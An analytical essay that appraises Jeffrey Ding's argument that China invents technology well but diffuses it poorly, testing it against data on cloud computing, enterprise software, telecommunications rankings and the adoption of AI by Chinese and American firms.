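# China's cloud and enterprise software gap in Jeffrey Ding's diffusion deficit argument

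## Ding's argument that adoption matters more than invention

In the study of international politics, a rising power has a "diffusion deficit" if it is good at inventing new technologies but poor at spreading them through its own economy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that China has one. Analysts usually judge China's technological strength by its patents, scientific papers and spending on research and development (R&D). Ding thinks these measures overstate that strength because they leave out how many ordinary firms use new technologies.

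China's record of adopting new technology is uneven. Its consumers took up mobile payments on a huge scale, and its high-speed rail network spread quickly. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Ding (2023) acknowledges both successes but treats them as exceptions. He says Chinese businesses were slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial robots, smart sensors, digital factories and the main kinds of industrial software.

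Cloud computing lets a firm use computing power in data centres over a network instead of buying and running its own servers. In a public cloud, many customers rent a provider's shared machines, while a private cloud serves one organisation. Providers sell the cloud in three layers: infrastructure services (raw computing and storage), platform services (tools for building and running applications) and software services (finished applications sold by subscription). Enterprise software is what organisations use to run their work, such as accounting, sales, production and data systems. Much of it now reaches customers through the cloud, so the two tend to grow or lag together.

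Ding first set out the argument at length in an August 2022 working paper. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding 2024), the published version, appeared online in 2023 and in the *Review of International Political Economy* in 2024. Ding argues that when a rising power is much better at inventing technologies than at adopting them, measures of invention alone give a misleading picture of whether it can sustain long-run economic growth. Ding contends that China is such a power, and so is far from being a science and technology superpower. Ding focuses on economic growth and largely leaves aside military power and prestige.

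### Why the two capacities can part

Ding defines innovation capacity as a state's ability to introduce technologies that are new to the world, and diffusion capacity as its ability to spread innovations through its own economy, wherever they came from. A country with strong innovation capacity and weak diffusion capacity has a diffusion deficit, and one with the reverse has a diffusion surplus.

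Adoption matters most for what economists call general-purpose technologies. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding said these technologies have three characteristics: they keep improving, they have uses in many industries, and they reach their full effect only when other technologies change to accommodate them. Electricity is the standard example. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. Most of the gains came when owners put small motors on individual machines and rearranged the factory floor. Adoption on this scale takes decades, so a country that invents such a technology can lose its lead in the meantime.

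Countries that are good at inventing technology are often good at adopting it too. Ding accepts that the pioneer of a technique has a head start in adopting it, and that outsiders struggle to copy a technology without the unwritten know-how of the people who developed it. But the speed of adoption also depends on other things, such as openness to trade, the skills of the workforce and the institutions that help firms acquire technology from elsewhere. Latecomers can even have an advantage, since they can install the newest equipment without first scrapping the old. Ding also cites an estimate by the economist Jakob Madsen, based on 135 years of data, that 93 percent of rich countries' gains in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) came from knowledge that originated abroad. If that is even roughly right, rich countries get richer mostly by using foreign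 inventions, but it does not follow that they differ much in how well they absorb them, as Ding's argument requires.

Steelmaking shows that a country can introduce a technology early and still be slow to adopt it widely. In the older method, ingot casting, workers poured molten steel into moulds, removed the moulds, then reheated the ingots and rolled them into shape. In continuous casting, the steel runs through an open-ended mould and comes out as a solid slab or bar. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Benefits of Increased Use of Continuous Casting by the U.S. Steel Industry* (1979), a memorandum from a research agency of the US Congress, put the time saved at five hours or more per batch and the gain in usable steel at 10 percent or more. The Soviet Union was among the first countries to introduce the process, but according to Ding's working paper, it made only 10.7 percent of its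 steel that way in 1980, compared with 59 percent in Japan, which had started five years later.

The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri distinguish between a technology's adoption lag, which is how late it arrives in a country, and its intensity of use, which is how heavily the country uses it after it arrives. The Soviet Union's adoption lag was five years shorter than Japan's, but Japan's intensity of use in 1980 was more than five times the Soviet figure. Ding's diffusion capacity mainly concerns intensity. The distinction matters for China too, because the date on which its first firms moved to the cloud is a poor guide to how much of the economy runs on it.

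Steel is a less tidy example than it looks, however. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Japan cast 50 percent of its steel continuously in 1978, the European Community 29 percent and the United States 14 percent. Among major steel industries, only the Soviet one did worse than the American. Japan had built many new plants in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when new plants had little reason to use any other method, while American companies had built few and hesitated to scrap ingot equipment that still worked. The agency did not attribute the American lag to a general weakness at adoption. The Soviet industry was unusually committed to open-hearth furnaces, which do not fit easily with continuous casting. Prices also mattered, and Nippon Steel (2013) credits the oil crises and the rising yen of the 1970s with speeding up Japanese adoption.

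Economists disagreed over whether the slow American adopters had made a mistake. *On the Explanation of the Efficient Diffusion of Steel Technology Across Nations*, a paper from the US Federal Trade Commission's Bureau of Economics, describes a long controversy in which several authors blamed inefficient decisions for the industry's decline. A firm with serviceable old equipment may be right to wait. The steel figures show that a country can pioneer a technology and still use little of it, but a low adoption rate in one industry is weak evidence about a whole country. Judged by steel alone, the United States in 1978 would have seemed to have a diffusion problem nearly as bad as the Soviet Union's.

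### The American surplus and the Soviet deficit

Ding tests the argument on two historical powers. One is the United States in the late nineteenth century, which had a diffusion surplus. In an interview with Johanna Costigan for *ChinaFile*, Ding said that the best American students went to Germany for their scientific training. German chemists made many of the discoveries, but American firms were better at applying chemical engineering across many industries. This was possible because oil refining, papermaking and food production share operations such as distilling and drying. American universities also had closer ties to commerce than European ones. Ranking countries by their star scientists would have underrated the United States, which later became the leading economic power.

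This is good evidence against the idea that the best inventor always wins. It is much weaker evidence that diffusion caused the rise of the United States, which also had a fast-growing population, a continental market and abundant raw materials. David Kang, a specialist in East Asian politics, makes a similar point about the later case of Japan in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on the book that Ding published after the article. Ding holds that Japan failed to overtake the United States in the 1990s because computers spread less widely through its economy. Kang answers that Japan was too small to overtake it anyway. Ding replies that the challenge was real, since Japan's total output reached 71 percent of the American level, with output per person at about 85 percent. Size would be an equally natural rival explanation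 for the American rise a century earlier.

The postwar Soviet Union is Ding's example of a diffusion deficit, and the case closer to his view of China. Between 1950 and 1970 it launched the first satellite, came to lead the world in R&D spending as a share of national output, and trained about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. But *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding's short restatement of the argument for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, cites a comparison of countries across nine fields of technology in which the Soviet Union ranked first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them throughout the economy. It also cites a 1969 Central Intelligence Agency assessment, which concluded that the average technology in use did not match that of the United States or Western Europe in any major branch of Soviet industry. By the 1970s Soviet productivity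 growth was slowing, and the earlier alarm about Soviet advances looked overdone.

It is open to question how many people were fooled, and for how long. Trachtenberg (2014), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance during the Cold War*, reviewed what the CIA and academic economists wrote at the time. There was real alarm in the late 1950s. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, warned Congress in 1959 that if Soviet industry kept growing at 8 or 9 percent a year, the gap between the two economies would be dangerously narrow by 1970. But in January 1964 the agency reported that growth had fallen below 2.5 percent in 1962 and 1963, partly because of bad harvests, and by 1966 its leading expert on the Soviet economy called the slowdown "a now well-known story". Towards the end of the decade, most Western specialists thought the slowdown had deep causes.

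These specialists did not need data on adoption to predict a Soviet slowdown. Abram Bergson of Harvard, the most prominent of them, reasoned from investment. A country can keep its stock of machines and buildings growing faster than its income only by investing an ever larger share of that income, which leaves an ever smaller share for consumption. If the invested share stays fixed, the stock's growth eventually drops to the growth rate of the economy. By this reasoning, Soviet growth would slow whether or not factories were slow to adopt new technology.

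This weakens Ding's case but does not refute it. Technological strength and economic growth are different things, and an analyst in 1966 could have doubted Soviet growth while still admiring Soviet science. The worst of the slowdown also came after the CIA wrote its 1969 report. By the agency's later estimate, which Trachtenberg reproduces, the Soviet economy grew 5.2 percent a year in the late 1960s, 3.7 percent in the early 1970s and 3.0 percent after that. The finding about technology in use therefore correctly suggested a decline before much of it had happened. But Bergson's reasoning suggested the same thing, and one country's history cannot separate the two explanations. The report is also slight evidence against the idea that everyone was looking only at invention, since the CIA was comparing the technology that factories used.

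Both cases are limited as tests because Ding picked them for their wide gap between invention and adoption, and the outcome was already known: a surplus preceded a rise and a deficit preceded a stall. A harder test would include countries that adopted well but stalled, or adopted badly but kept rising, and would fix the measure of diffusion before looking at growth. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers in the Drezner and colleagues roundtable, make the related criticism that Ding's book should specify beforehand which institutions make for good diffusion, rather than infer this from the fact that diffusion occurred. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, adds that nobody can reliably recognise a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding concedes that forecasts will be imperfect but points to methods that try, such as counting how many different classes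 of patent use a technology's vocabulary. The historical cases establish that a large gap can exist and can mislead people who look only at invention, but not how often this happens.

### Measuring China's deficit

Governments and international bodies routinely track R&D budgets, patents and publications, but indicators of diffusion take more work to find, as Ding told Costigan. To measure diffusion in China, Ding therefore used indicators from the Global Innovation Index, an annual comparison of countries by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The 2020 edition used 80 indicators, which WIPO (2020) grouped into five "input" pillars, for conditions that enable innovation, and two "output" pillars, for its results. Neither grouping corresponds to diffusion, so Ding sorted indicators into two new groups.

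The quality of a country's top three universities and the R&D spending of its top three firms went under innovation capacity. The strength of links between businesses and universities went under diffusion capacity. For each country Ding then took its world rank on every indicator in a group and averaged them, so that a lower number is better. Ding reports these results for 2020:

| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Gap |
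|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China is about two places behind the United States on innovation and about twenty places behind on diffusion. As a check, Ding's working paper repeats the exercise with the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index and gets averages for China of about 15 on innovation and 44 on diffusion.

The agreement between the two indexes is reassuring, though they are not fully independent. WIPO takes its indicator of collaboration between universities and industry from the Forum's survey of business executives, which the Forum also uses in its own index. If executives in China are unusually pessimistic about such collaboration, their answers will affect both results.

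An average of ranks also loses a good deal of information, because a rank records the order of countries and not the distance between them. On an indicator where fifty countries have nearly the same score, a trivial difference can lower a country's rank by thirty places. On another, the country in second place may be far behind the leader. The average also doesn't show where a weakness lies. In a group of ten indicators, China could average 47.2 by ranking around 47th on all of them, or by ranking 40th on nine and 112th on the last. It would have a general problem with adoption in the first case and a single serious weakness in the second.

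Sorting the indicators into innovation and diffusion also takes judgement. Joint research between a university and a company could belong in either group, because it may spread an existing technique or invent a new one. University quality is also ambiguous, since a good university makes discoveries and trains the engineers who bring other people's discoveries into firms. Moving one indicator would change the size of China's gap, but it would take several such moves to eliminate it, so the direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. For example, if each group held ten indicators and Ding moved one on which China ranked fifth from innovation to diffusion, the gap would shrink only from about 33 places to about 29.

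The United States ranks 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation in the table, yet few people would say that it suffers from a diffusion deficit. Some of the gap probably comes from the indicators. A measure based on a country's best three universities or biggest three corporate research budgets favours very large countries, because they need only a few outstanding institutions to score well. Size doesn't help in the same way on an indicator of how well the typical firm connects with a university, so small rich countries can take many of the top places. China, as the second-largest economy, would benefit in the innovation column just as the United States does. If the American gap is used as a crude baseline, China's excess is about 18 places, which is substantial but only a little over half of its raw gap.

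China was also a middle-income country in 2020, and an average rank of 47 among some 130 economies is not obviously poor for one. The gap might exist because China invents unusually well for its income and adopts about as well as one would expect. That would still be a diffusion deficit by Ding's definition, and invention would still be a bad guide to the state of the wider economy. But the forecast would be less gloomy, since China would have much proven technology left to adopt. Determining whether China adopts poorly for its income would require comparing it with countries at a similar income level, not just with the United States.

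Ding also cites the International Telecommunication Union's ICT Development Index, which combines access to and use of information and communications technology. Using a 2017 report, Ding puts China 83rd in the world, 67 places behind the United States. Most of the index's components count households, individuals and subscriptions, not firms, so China's low rank fits awkwardly with the contrast between eager consumers and slow businesses.

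The conditions for diffusion also differ from diffusion itself. Links between universities and businesses may help a technology spread, but they are not a measure of how many firms use it. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, asks what counts as successful uptake, and by whose metrics. For Chinese business, the most direct answer would be adoption rates for particular technologies. The rates that Ding cites for cloud computing, factory equipment and industrial software come from Chinese-language reports of 2019 and 2020, one of them by the research institute of Alibaba, which sells cloud services.

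## What the figures on cloud and business software show

China's consumers took to digital technology well before most of its businesses did. In *Public cloud in China* (2018), Kannan and Thomas of the consulting firm McKinsey note that the country had the world's largest e-commerce market and thriving mobile payments, while most companies still ran their computing in their own data centres. Ding acknowledges the consumer successes and bases his claim of weak diffusion on businesses. The figures behind that claim mostly date from 2013 to 2020 and vary widely in quality.

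### Cloud's share of IT budgets

The most useful figures compare the share of companies' IT spending that goes to the cloud. Kannan and Thomas calculated this share by dividing cloud spending by total enterprise spending on software, IT services and infrastructure, using data from expert interviews and the market research firms Gartner and IDC.

| Cloud as % of enterprise IT spending | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 |
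|---|---|---|---|
| China, public cloud | 1.4 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| China, private cloud | 4.4 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| **China, total** | **5.8** | **9.1** | **14.4** |
| United States, public cloud | 11.4 | 17.1 | 23.9 |
| United States, private cloud | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| **United States, total** | **13.6** | **21.0** | **29.1** |

In 2017 the American share was about twice the Chinese one. For public cloud alone it was 3.7 times as large, while Chinese companies spent the larger share on private cloud. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether private cloud counts as adoption. It should count to some extent, because it lets a company pool its machines and allocate them as needed. But the company must still pay for dedicated capacity, which few small firms can afford.

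Chinese official data show a similar split. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2019), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, valued the 2018 market at 43.7 billion yuan for public cloud and 52.5 billion for private cloud. Public cloud was growing by 65 percent a year and private cloud by 23 percent, and the academy expected public cloud to be larger by 2022.

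Whether China was catching up in public cloud depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. The American share was eight times China's in 2013 and less than four times China's in 2017, but the difference between the two shares grew from 10 percentage points to more than 17. China was growing quickly from almost nothing, while the United States was adding more each year in absolute terms.

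China's total in 2017 was close to the American total in 2013. China may simply have been four years behind, in which case it would have reached 29 percent in about 2021 and the gap would be a modest adoption lag. Or its share might level off well below the American one, which would mean less intensive use and so a lasting diffusion deficit. Three data points are too few to tell which is right. But the public cloud figures are evidence against a uniform four-year delay, because China's 6.5 percent in 2017 was still far below the 11.4 percent that the United States had reached in 2013.

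The cloud's share of IT spending also doesn't show how much firms spend on IT overall. JS Tan, a doctoral candidate at MIT who studies the cloud industry, cites a 2014 McKinsey estimate that Chinese firms spent only 2 percent of their revenue on IT, half the global average. If 14.4 percent of that IT spending went to the cloud, it would equal about 0.3 percent of revenue. A firm with an average IT budget and the American cloud share would spend nearly 1.2 percent, or four times as much. This is a rough estimate because it combines figures from different years and uses a global average for American firms.

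Figures for the whole market also show a gap. In *China's Fast-Growing Cloud Computing Sector Still Lags*, Li (2019) reported an estimate by the International Institute of Technology and Economy, a research body under China's cabinet, that the Chinese cloud market in 2018 was 8 percent of the size of the American one, although China's economy was roughly two-thirds as large as America's. Much of the difference probably came from Chinese companies spending little on IT of any kind, so the budget shares in the table, if anything, understate the gap between the two countries' businesses.

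### The claim that 85 percent of American firms used the cloud

In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding told the Senate Intelligence Committee that cloud adoption among American firms averaged over 85 percent in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. The testimony attributes this to an influential index without naming it. Ding's later essay *China's AI Implementation Gap* repeats the figure and cites a June 2020 report on cloud security companies by DongXing Securities, a Chinese brokerage.

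The comparison probably did not originate with the brokerage. Eight months earlier, Li had reported it from the International Institute of Technology and Economy, whose deputy chief, Qu Shuangshi, put cloud use in 2018 at over 85 percent of companies in the United States, around 70 percent in the European Union and about 40 percent in China. Li's article does not say who surveyed the companies or what counted as use. Mizuho Bank's *企業のクラウド利用の推進に関するガイドライン（2018～2020年）*, a Japanese briefing on a guide that China's industry ministry issued in August 2018, had already put Chinese usage at about 40 percent, so that figure can't cover the whole of 2018.

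The European figure of 70 percent looks wrong. According to Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by more than one out of four enterprises* (2018), 26 percent of EU firms with at least ten workers bought cloud services that year. Even among firms with 250 workers or more, the rate was only 56 percent. Eurostat counted only purchased services, so it would have missed companies that used only their own private clouds, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. More likely, the institute's figure came from a survey of larger or more digital firms. Comparing Eurostat's 26 percent with the Chinese 40 percent would make Europe look worse at adoption than China, which is a good reason not to mix rates from different surveys. The 85 percent also warrants caution, because the institute presented it alongside the European figure.

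The Chinese figure also has problems. The institute reported that over 90 percent of companies in many industries, including manufacturing, finance, transport and health care, did not use the cloud. If those industries held half of China's companies, at least 70 percent of the remaining companies would have to use it for the overall rate to reach 40 percent. The figure for finance is especially hard to reconcile with Kannan and Thomas's early 2018 survey of 504 Chinese enterprises, in which 65 percent of financial companies reported some spending on public cloud. Their sample included many large companies, and the measured rate depends heavily on which companies are surveyed.

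Even a well-run survey of this kind would measure something different from the budget figures. It would measure the share of firms that use the cloud, so a shop that rents one server for its website would count the same as a manufacturer that runs all its operations in the cloud. If every firm in a country did what the shop does, adoption would be 100 percent, yet the cloud might account for only 1 or 2 percent of IT spending.

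If 40 percent of Chinese firms used the cloud and cloud services made up 14.4 percent of all IT spending, the average user would have spent about 36 percent of its IT budget on them. The same calculation gives about 34 percent for the United States. Both estimates assume that users and non-users have IT budgets of similar size, which is not quite right for either country. On these numbers, the whole gap would lie in how many firms used the cloud, not in how heavily they used it.

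A Chinese cloud industry forecast, *2019年中国云计算产业发展形势展望*, listed shallow use among the industry's problems and expected attention to shift from how many firms were on the cloud to how well they used it. The industry ministry's 2018 guide had set a target of a million more firms on the cloud by 2020. Nineteen provinces and cities had policies promoting this by October 2018. Officials can meet such a target by signing up firms that then barely use the cloud. Of the two measures, the budget share is better evidence for Ding's argument because it reflects how much firms use the cloud and doesn't rely on a survey of unknown origin.

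### Small firms, factories and business software

Ding's essay gives two figures for small and medium-sized Chinese firms. The first, from a 2016 journal article by Nir Kshetri, is that only 5 percent used cloud hosting in 2013. Ding gives no comparable American figure. Eurostat's rate for all EU firms with at least ten workers was 19 percent in 2014, which suggests that China was behind, though the two surveys may define firms or cloud services differently. The Chinese figure is also too old to describe Chinese business now.

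The other number comes from a 2020 market report by Synced, a Chinese technology publication, which found that less than a tenth of small and medium-sized firms had started "digital intelligentization" projects. Ding explains the term as using predictions from data to improve a business, for example by personalising recommendations, generating designs or optimising a supply chain. A firm could keep its accounts, orders and stock on modern software without doing any of this. Without a figure for American firms on the same definition, one can't tell whether the Chinese share is low.

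Neither the testimony nor the essay gives adoption rates for the factory technologies and industrial software on Ding's list. Both cite the Synced report, the report from Alibaba's research institute, and a November 2020 article whose title is about Germany's system of industrial and university research. Any of these may contain good data, but in the testimony Ding says only that adoption was slow, not how slow or compared with whom.

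The McKinsey survey has more direct evidence on business software. Kannan and Thomas asked about 120 companies, all fairly heavy users of outside cloud services, how they divided their spending on IT infrastructure. Consumer applications took 11.3 percent, which the companies expected to rise to 16.6 percent by 2021. Collaboration and productivity tools took 4.8 percent. Enterprise resource planning, the software that ties together a company's accounts, orders and stock, took 0.7 percent. Such software may not need much hardware, and the survey had no American companies for comparison. Still, even these companies, which were ahead of most in China, spent far more on consumer applications than on software for their internal operations.

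Internet companies accounted for 60.3 percent of China's cloud sales, according to the International Institute of Technology and Economy, and every internet company in the McKinsey survey bought some public cloud services. The consumer shopping and payment apps that Ding treats as exceptions were thus among the major buyers of cloud services, so total cloud sales overstate adoption by the rest of Chinese business.

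### The telecommunications ranking

Ding cites an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) ranking that puts China 83rd, 67 places behind the United States, but this gap mistakenly combines China's 2016 rank with America's 2017 rank. ITU's *Measuring the Information Society Report 2017* (2017) ranks China 80th and the United States 16th, a gap of 64 places. In the 2016 index, China was 83rd and the United States 15th, a gap of 68. The error makes almost no difference.

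The age of the data matters more, because the 2017 index describes the end of 2016 and Ding was still using it in the September 2024 article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. China also ranked higher on the index's measure of use (69th) than on skills (81st), which ITU estimated from schooling, or access (89th). According to ITU, countries at China's level tended to score especially low on fixed telephone lines and fixed broadband, but the number of landlines per person is a poor measure of whether companies use modern software.

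ITU has since replaced the index with one that scores countries out of 100 and does not rank them. In ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2026), China scores 94.4, up from 84.4 in 2023. That is level with Japan (94.3) and ahead of France (91.9) and Germany (90.4). ITU warns against comparing the new scores with those of 2017 or earlier, so they can't be used to work out how many places China has climbed. Still, it would be hard now to call China poorly connected. The new index covers internet use, mobile coverage, data traffic and prices, among other things, but has no indicator for business software or cloud services. The improvement therefore removes one of Ding's supporting figures but doesn't show that Chinese companies have caught up.

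### Newer evidence

*China cloud market turns to compliance & resilience* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a study by the research firm Forrester in which 75 percent of cloud decision-makers at Chinese enterprises had more than six years' experience with public cloud. Their companies' focus was shifting from basic infrastructure migration towards analytics, AI and the modernisation of older systems. Forrester surveyed only people who already manage cloud services, so we can't tell from its study how many firms still use none. The findings do suggest that the shallow use of 2018 has deepened among established customers.

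Private cloud has remained popular. In the same study, 92 percent of decision-makers used a hybrid approach, which combines public services with a private environment. Kannan and Thomas had expected this in 2018. Comparisons based on public cloud alone will therefore continue to make China look further behind than comparisons based on all cloud spending.

The gap also remains wide in the kinds of cloud service that companies buy. In a 2025 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Tan wrote that China's cloud industry depends heavily on infrastructure services and earns much less than its American rivals from platform services. American providers also get most of their revenue from infrastructure, so the difference is one of degree. Tan thinks this difference matters because a company can move its existing systems onto rented machines without changing how it works, whereas platform services tend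 to become part of its operations. Tan even calls China's subscription software ecosystem non-existent, which is surely an exaggeration but fits the low spending on business software in the McKinsey survey.

Tan's comparisons of overall size are less helpful for judging adoption. Amazon's cloud business alone earned more than the entire Chinese cloud sector, and the United States had 51 percent of the world's data-centre capacity against China's 16 percent. But American providers sell to customers worldwide, so neither figure measures how much American companies use the cloud. Prices also distort the revenue comparison. Alibaba cut the prices of its core products by 15 to 50 percent in 2023, and its main competitors followed within a month. Price cuts reduce the revenue from a given amount of computing, so part of the revenue gap reflects lower Chinese prices, which ought to help adoption.

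Industrial robots are the item on Ding's list most likely to be out of date. China has bought more of them than any other country every year since 2013. It also has far more factory workers than the United States, so total purchases overstate how automated its factories are. Even so, a general claim from 2019 or 2020 that Chinese businesses are slow to adopt robots needs newer evidence.

The 2025 Network Readiness Index, an annual comparison of how well countries use digital technology, also shows a contrast between Chinese consumers and businesses. It ranks the United States first overall and China 24th, with China first for individuals and 25th for businesses. China's overall score is well above what its income per person would predict, which counts against the idea that it is bad at adopting digital technology for a country of its means. But that score includes the excellent results for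 individuals, so Chinese businesses alone may be much closer to the level that income would predict. They rank behind the United States but are hardly backward, which fits a narrower version of Ding's claim, in which Chinese businesses trail both the country's own consumers and the American frontier.

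## Why Chinese businesses were slow to adopt cloud, and whether AI is following

Most Chinese firms had little reason to adopt cloud computing quickly. Tan points out that software and computing services cost money immediately, while any productivity gains come later, if at all. Where wages are low and workers have little legal protection, a firm can hire more people instead. Banks and business-service firms, which spend heavily on IT, led the move to the cloud in the United States. China's economy, however, is dominated by manufacturing and construction, which spend little on IT.

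A firm that does want to modernise often has to reorganise first. If two branches of a company record the same customer under different names and approve orders by different routes, a shared sales system won't work properly until someone cleans up the records and settles on one procedure. According to Tan, many Chinese firms lack structured data and standard procedures, so they use the cloud only for simple jobs such as hosting a website.

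Low IT spending can't explain why the cloud took a smaller share of IT budgets in China than in the United States, since a firm with a small budget could still spend most of it on the cloud. Cheap labour isn't a full explanation either, because Chinese factories were buying many robots in the same years.

In Kannan and Thomas's survey for McKinsey, which gives better clues about the budget share, 66 percent of respondents said the cost and difficulty of migration was a major barrier. Most Chinese companies had older systems that were hard to move and varied widely. In the United States, one product had over 90 percent of the market for virtualisation, which lets software run independently of a particular machine. The leading product in China had 50 percent, so cloud providers there had to build migration tools for several systems. Unlike providers elsewhere, they also couldn't promise customers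 lower IT costs in the first few years.

Security was a barrier for 61 percent. American companies often named security as an advantage of the cloud, but Chinese providers varied in how well they protected data, and a customer that chose one with weak protection could break strict rules on storing and transmitting data.

### Weak suppliers and a cautious state

In the United States, business software often brought customers to the cloud. Tan's example is Apache Spark, a free program for analysing large amounts of data. The American company Databricks sells a managed version that works smoothly with Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, so firms that want Spark can easily start renting cloud computing too. Consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte help firms plan and make the move. Tan finds that China has few such software companies or consultancies. This shortage is probably both a cause and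 a result of slow cloud adoption, because software firms and consultancies grow where customers will pay for them.

Kannan and Thomas credit price cuts with speeding American adoption, but Tan objects that China's price wars help keep providers in basic infrastructure, where margins are thin. State-owned telecommunications companies such as China Mobile are good at building data centres but have little experience with software, and patient state financing lets them sustain price cuts longer than private rivals can. The government also treats computing capacity as a strategic resource, much like energy, and prioritises expanding it. Price wars therefore better explain why Chinese firms use the cloud for simple tasks than why many don't use it at all.

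Ding puts more weight on government control of information. Data localisation rules, which keep data inside the country, and internet censorship made it hard for small businesses to use foreign services such as Dropbox or to reach files on servers abroad. Large state-owned enterprises worried about data security and hesitated to hand their data centres to outside providers. The restrictions probably kept some firms from using their preferred supplier. In the McKinsey survey, 30 percent of companies said they would rather work with a global provider that had facilities and a licence in China. But firms that couldn't use foreign services could still use Alibaba or Tencent.

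Neither Tan nor Ding estimates how much each cause contributed, and it matters for AI which were strongest. Distrust of outside providers is a problem specific to the cloud, and firms may be able to get AI another way. Disordered records and reluctance to pay for software would hold back AI however firms got it.

### From the cloud to AI

Ding calls cloud computing essential to implementing AI and expects cloud services to be an important channel for spreading it. Large AI models need expensive chips, which a cloud provider can buy and share among many customers. A firm that already keeps its records with the provider can add an AI service to its subscription, while other firms have to move or connect their data first.

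Evidence from American factories gives this some support. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that 22.8 percent of plants used any AI in 2021. AI use was correlated with cloud computing and predictive analytics, but not with older on-site IT systems. Well-run plants might adopt both the cloud and AI without one leading to the other. Larger plants and those with more structured management were also more likely to use AI. The data predate ChatGPT, which made AI available to anyone with a web browser.

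Ding's evidence of an "implementation gap" for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, comes from a report by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone that he discussed in a September 2023 newsletter. The report said many companies were not really using the models, which performed poorly on specialised industrial tasks, took a lot of labour and money to adapt, and were hard to compare. But this was less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, when even eager firms would have had little to show. Models have improved greatly since, so the complaint about performance carries less weight now. Ding also acknowledges that the gap was not unique to China. In an April 2024 survey, only 7 percent of Americans used ChatGPT daily.

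A shortage of skills may last longer. Ding reports that China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and that a Chinese ministry put the shortage at 5 million people. Many universities lacked the computing power and data to give students practical experience.

Censorship seems to have been less of an obstacle than Ding feared. Draft rules from April 2023 would have made developers verify the truth of their training data, which is hard when the data include much of the internet. The government later relaxed some provisions. By early 2026, the internet regulator had recorded more than 1,177 registrations of generative AI services, according to *The AI Race Goes Global*, an article from Harvard Business School's AI Institute.

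### Running AI without the cloud

A company that distrusts the cloud can now run AI on its own servers and keep its data in-house by using open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading AI developers, release such models.

Sinocities' newsletter article *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China* draws on a month of conversations in the country. Nearly everyone who discussed company policy said their employer generally banned putting corporate data into cloud AI systems, whether Chinese or American. A co-founder of a medical-imaging company in Shanghai had bought Nvidia chips and set up racks of servers at headquarters. A manager at a cloud firm said that contracts often go unenforced and that data leaks are a huge problem. The distrust that slowed cloud adoption also pushes firms towards open-weight models,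 which they can run on their own servers, although according to the article, low cost is probably an even bigger reason for these models' popularity.

These conversations can't show how common private deployment is. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026) also describes a surge of it in insurance, manufacturing and government, but gives no count. If private deployment is widespread, Ding's inference from low cloud adoption to low AI use among Chinese firms is much weaker.

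A firm that runs a model in-house doesn't have to trust a provider with its data or move all its systems to someone else's machines. But it still has to put its records in order. A model that predicts late deliveries, for example, needs usable order, stock and transport records wherever it runs. The firm also needs people to install, secure and update the system, which a cloud provider would otherwise do, and it has to pay for servers that may stand idle for much of the day. A large manufacturer with its own engineers can manage this more easily than a small firm can. The small firm could rent the same model cheaply online, but it would then be using a cloud service.

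The government has tried to get companies to share data through exchanges in cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen. Sinocities reports that most of these exchanges trade very little because companies fear regulation and theft by competitors.

### How many people and firms use AI

Estimates of AI use in China differ by hundreds of millions of people. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 percent of people in China used a generative AI product in 2025 (The Wire China, 2026). The China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes the official internet statistics, counted 602 million users in December 2025, or 42.8 percent of the population. Even if Microsoft's percentage applied to the whole population, it would equal only about 230 million people.

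Part of the difference may come from what counts as use. According to The Wire China, Chinese internet companies build AI into apps that people already have, so user counts can be inflated by people who never went looking for AI. Counts can also be too low because they miss people who download and adapt open-weight models, whose use is hard to track.

Georgetown Law's *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* puts Microsoft's figure for American AI use at 31.3 percent of working-age people in early 2026, almost double the Chinese figure for 2025. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41 percent of American workers said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. If roughly 70 percent of working-age Americans have jobs, those AI users make up about 29 percent of the age group. Microsoft's figure would then include hardly anyone who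 uses AI only outside work, so Microsoft probably undercounts AI use in the United States as well. Microsoft may still be right that Americans use AI more, but comparing China's official 42.8 percent with Microsoft's 31.3 percent for the United States would wrongly suggest that China was ahead.

Personal use is also a poor guide to firms' use of AI, since employees may use a chatbot that their company neither provides nor allows. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses directly, and it used to ask whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 percent in early August 2025, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). The bureau widened the question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026). The share had been 10 percent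 in October. It was between 17 and 20 percent from December to May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Most of that jump surely came from the new wording.

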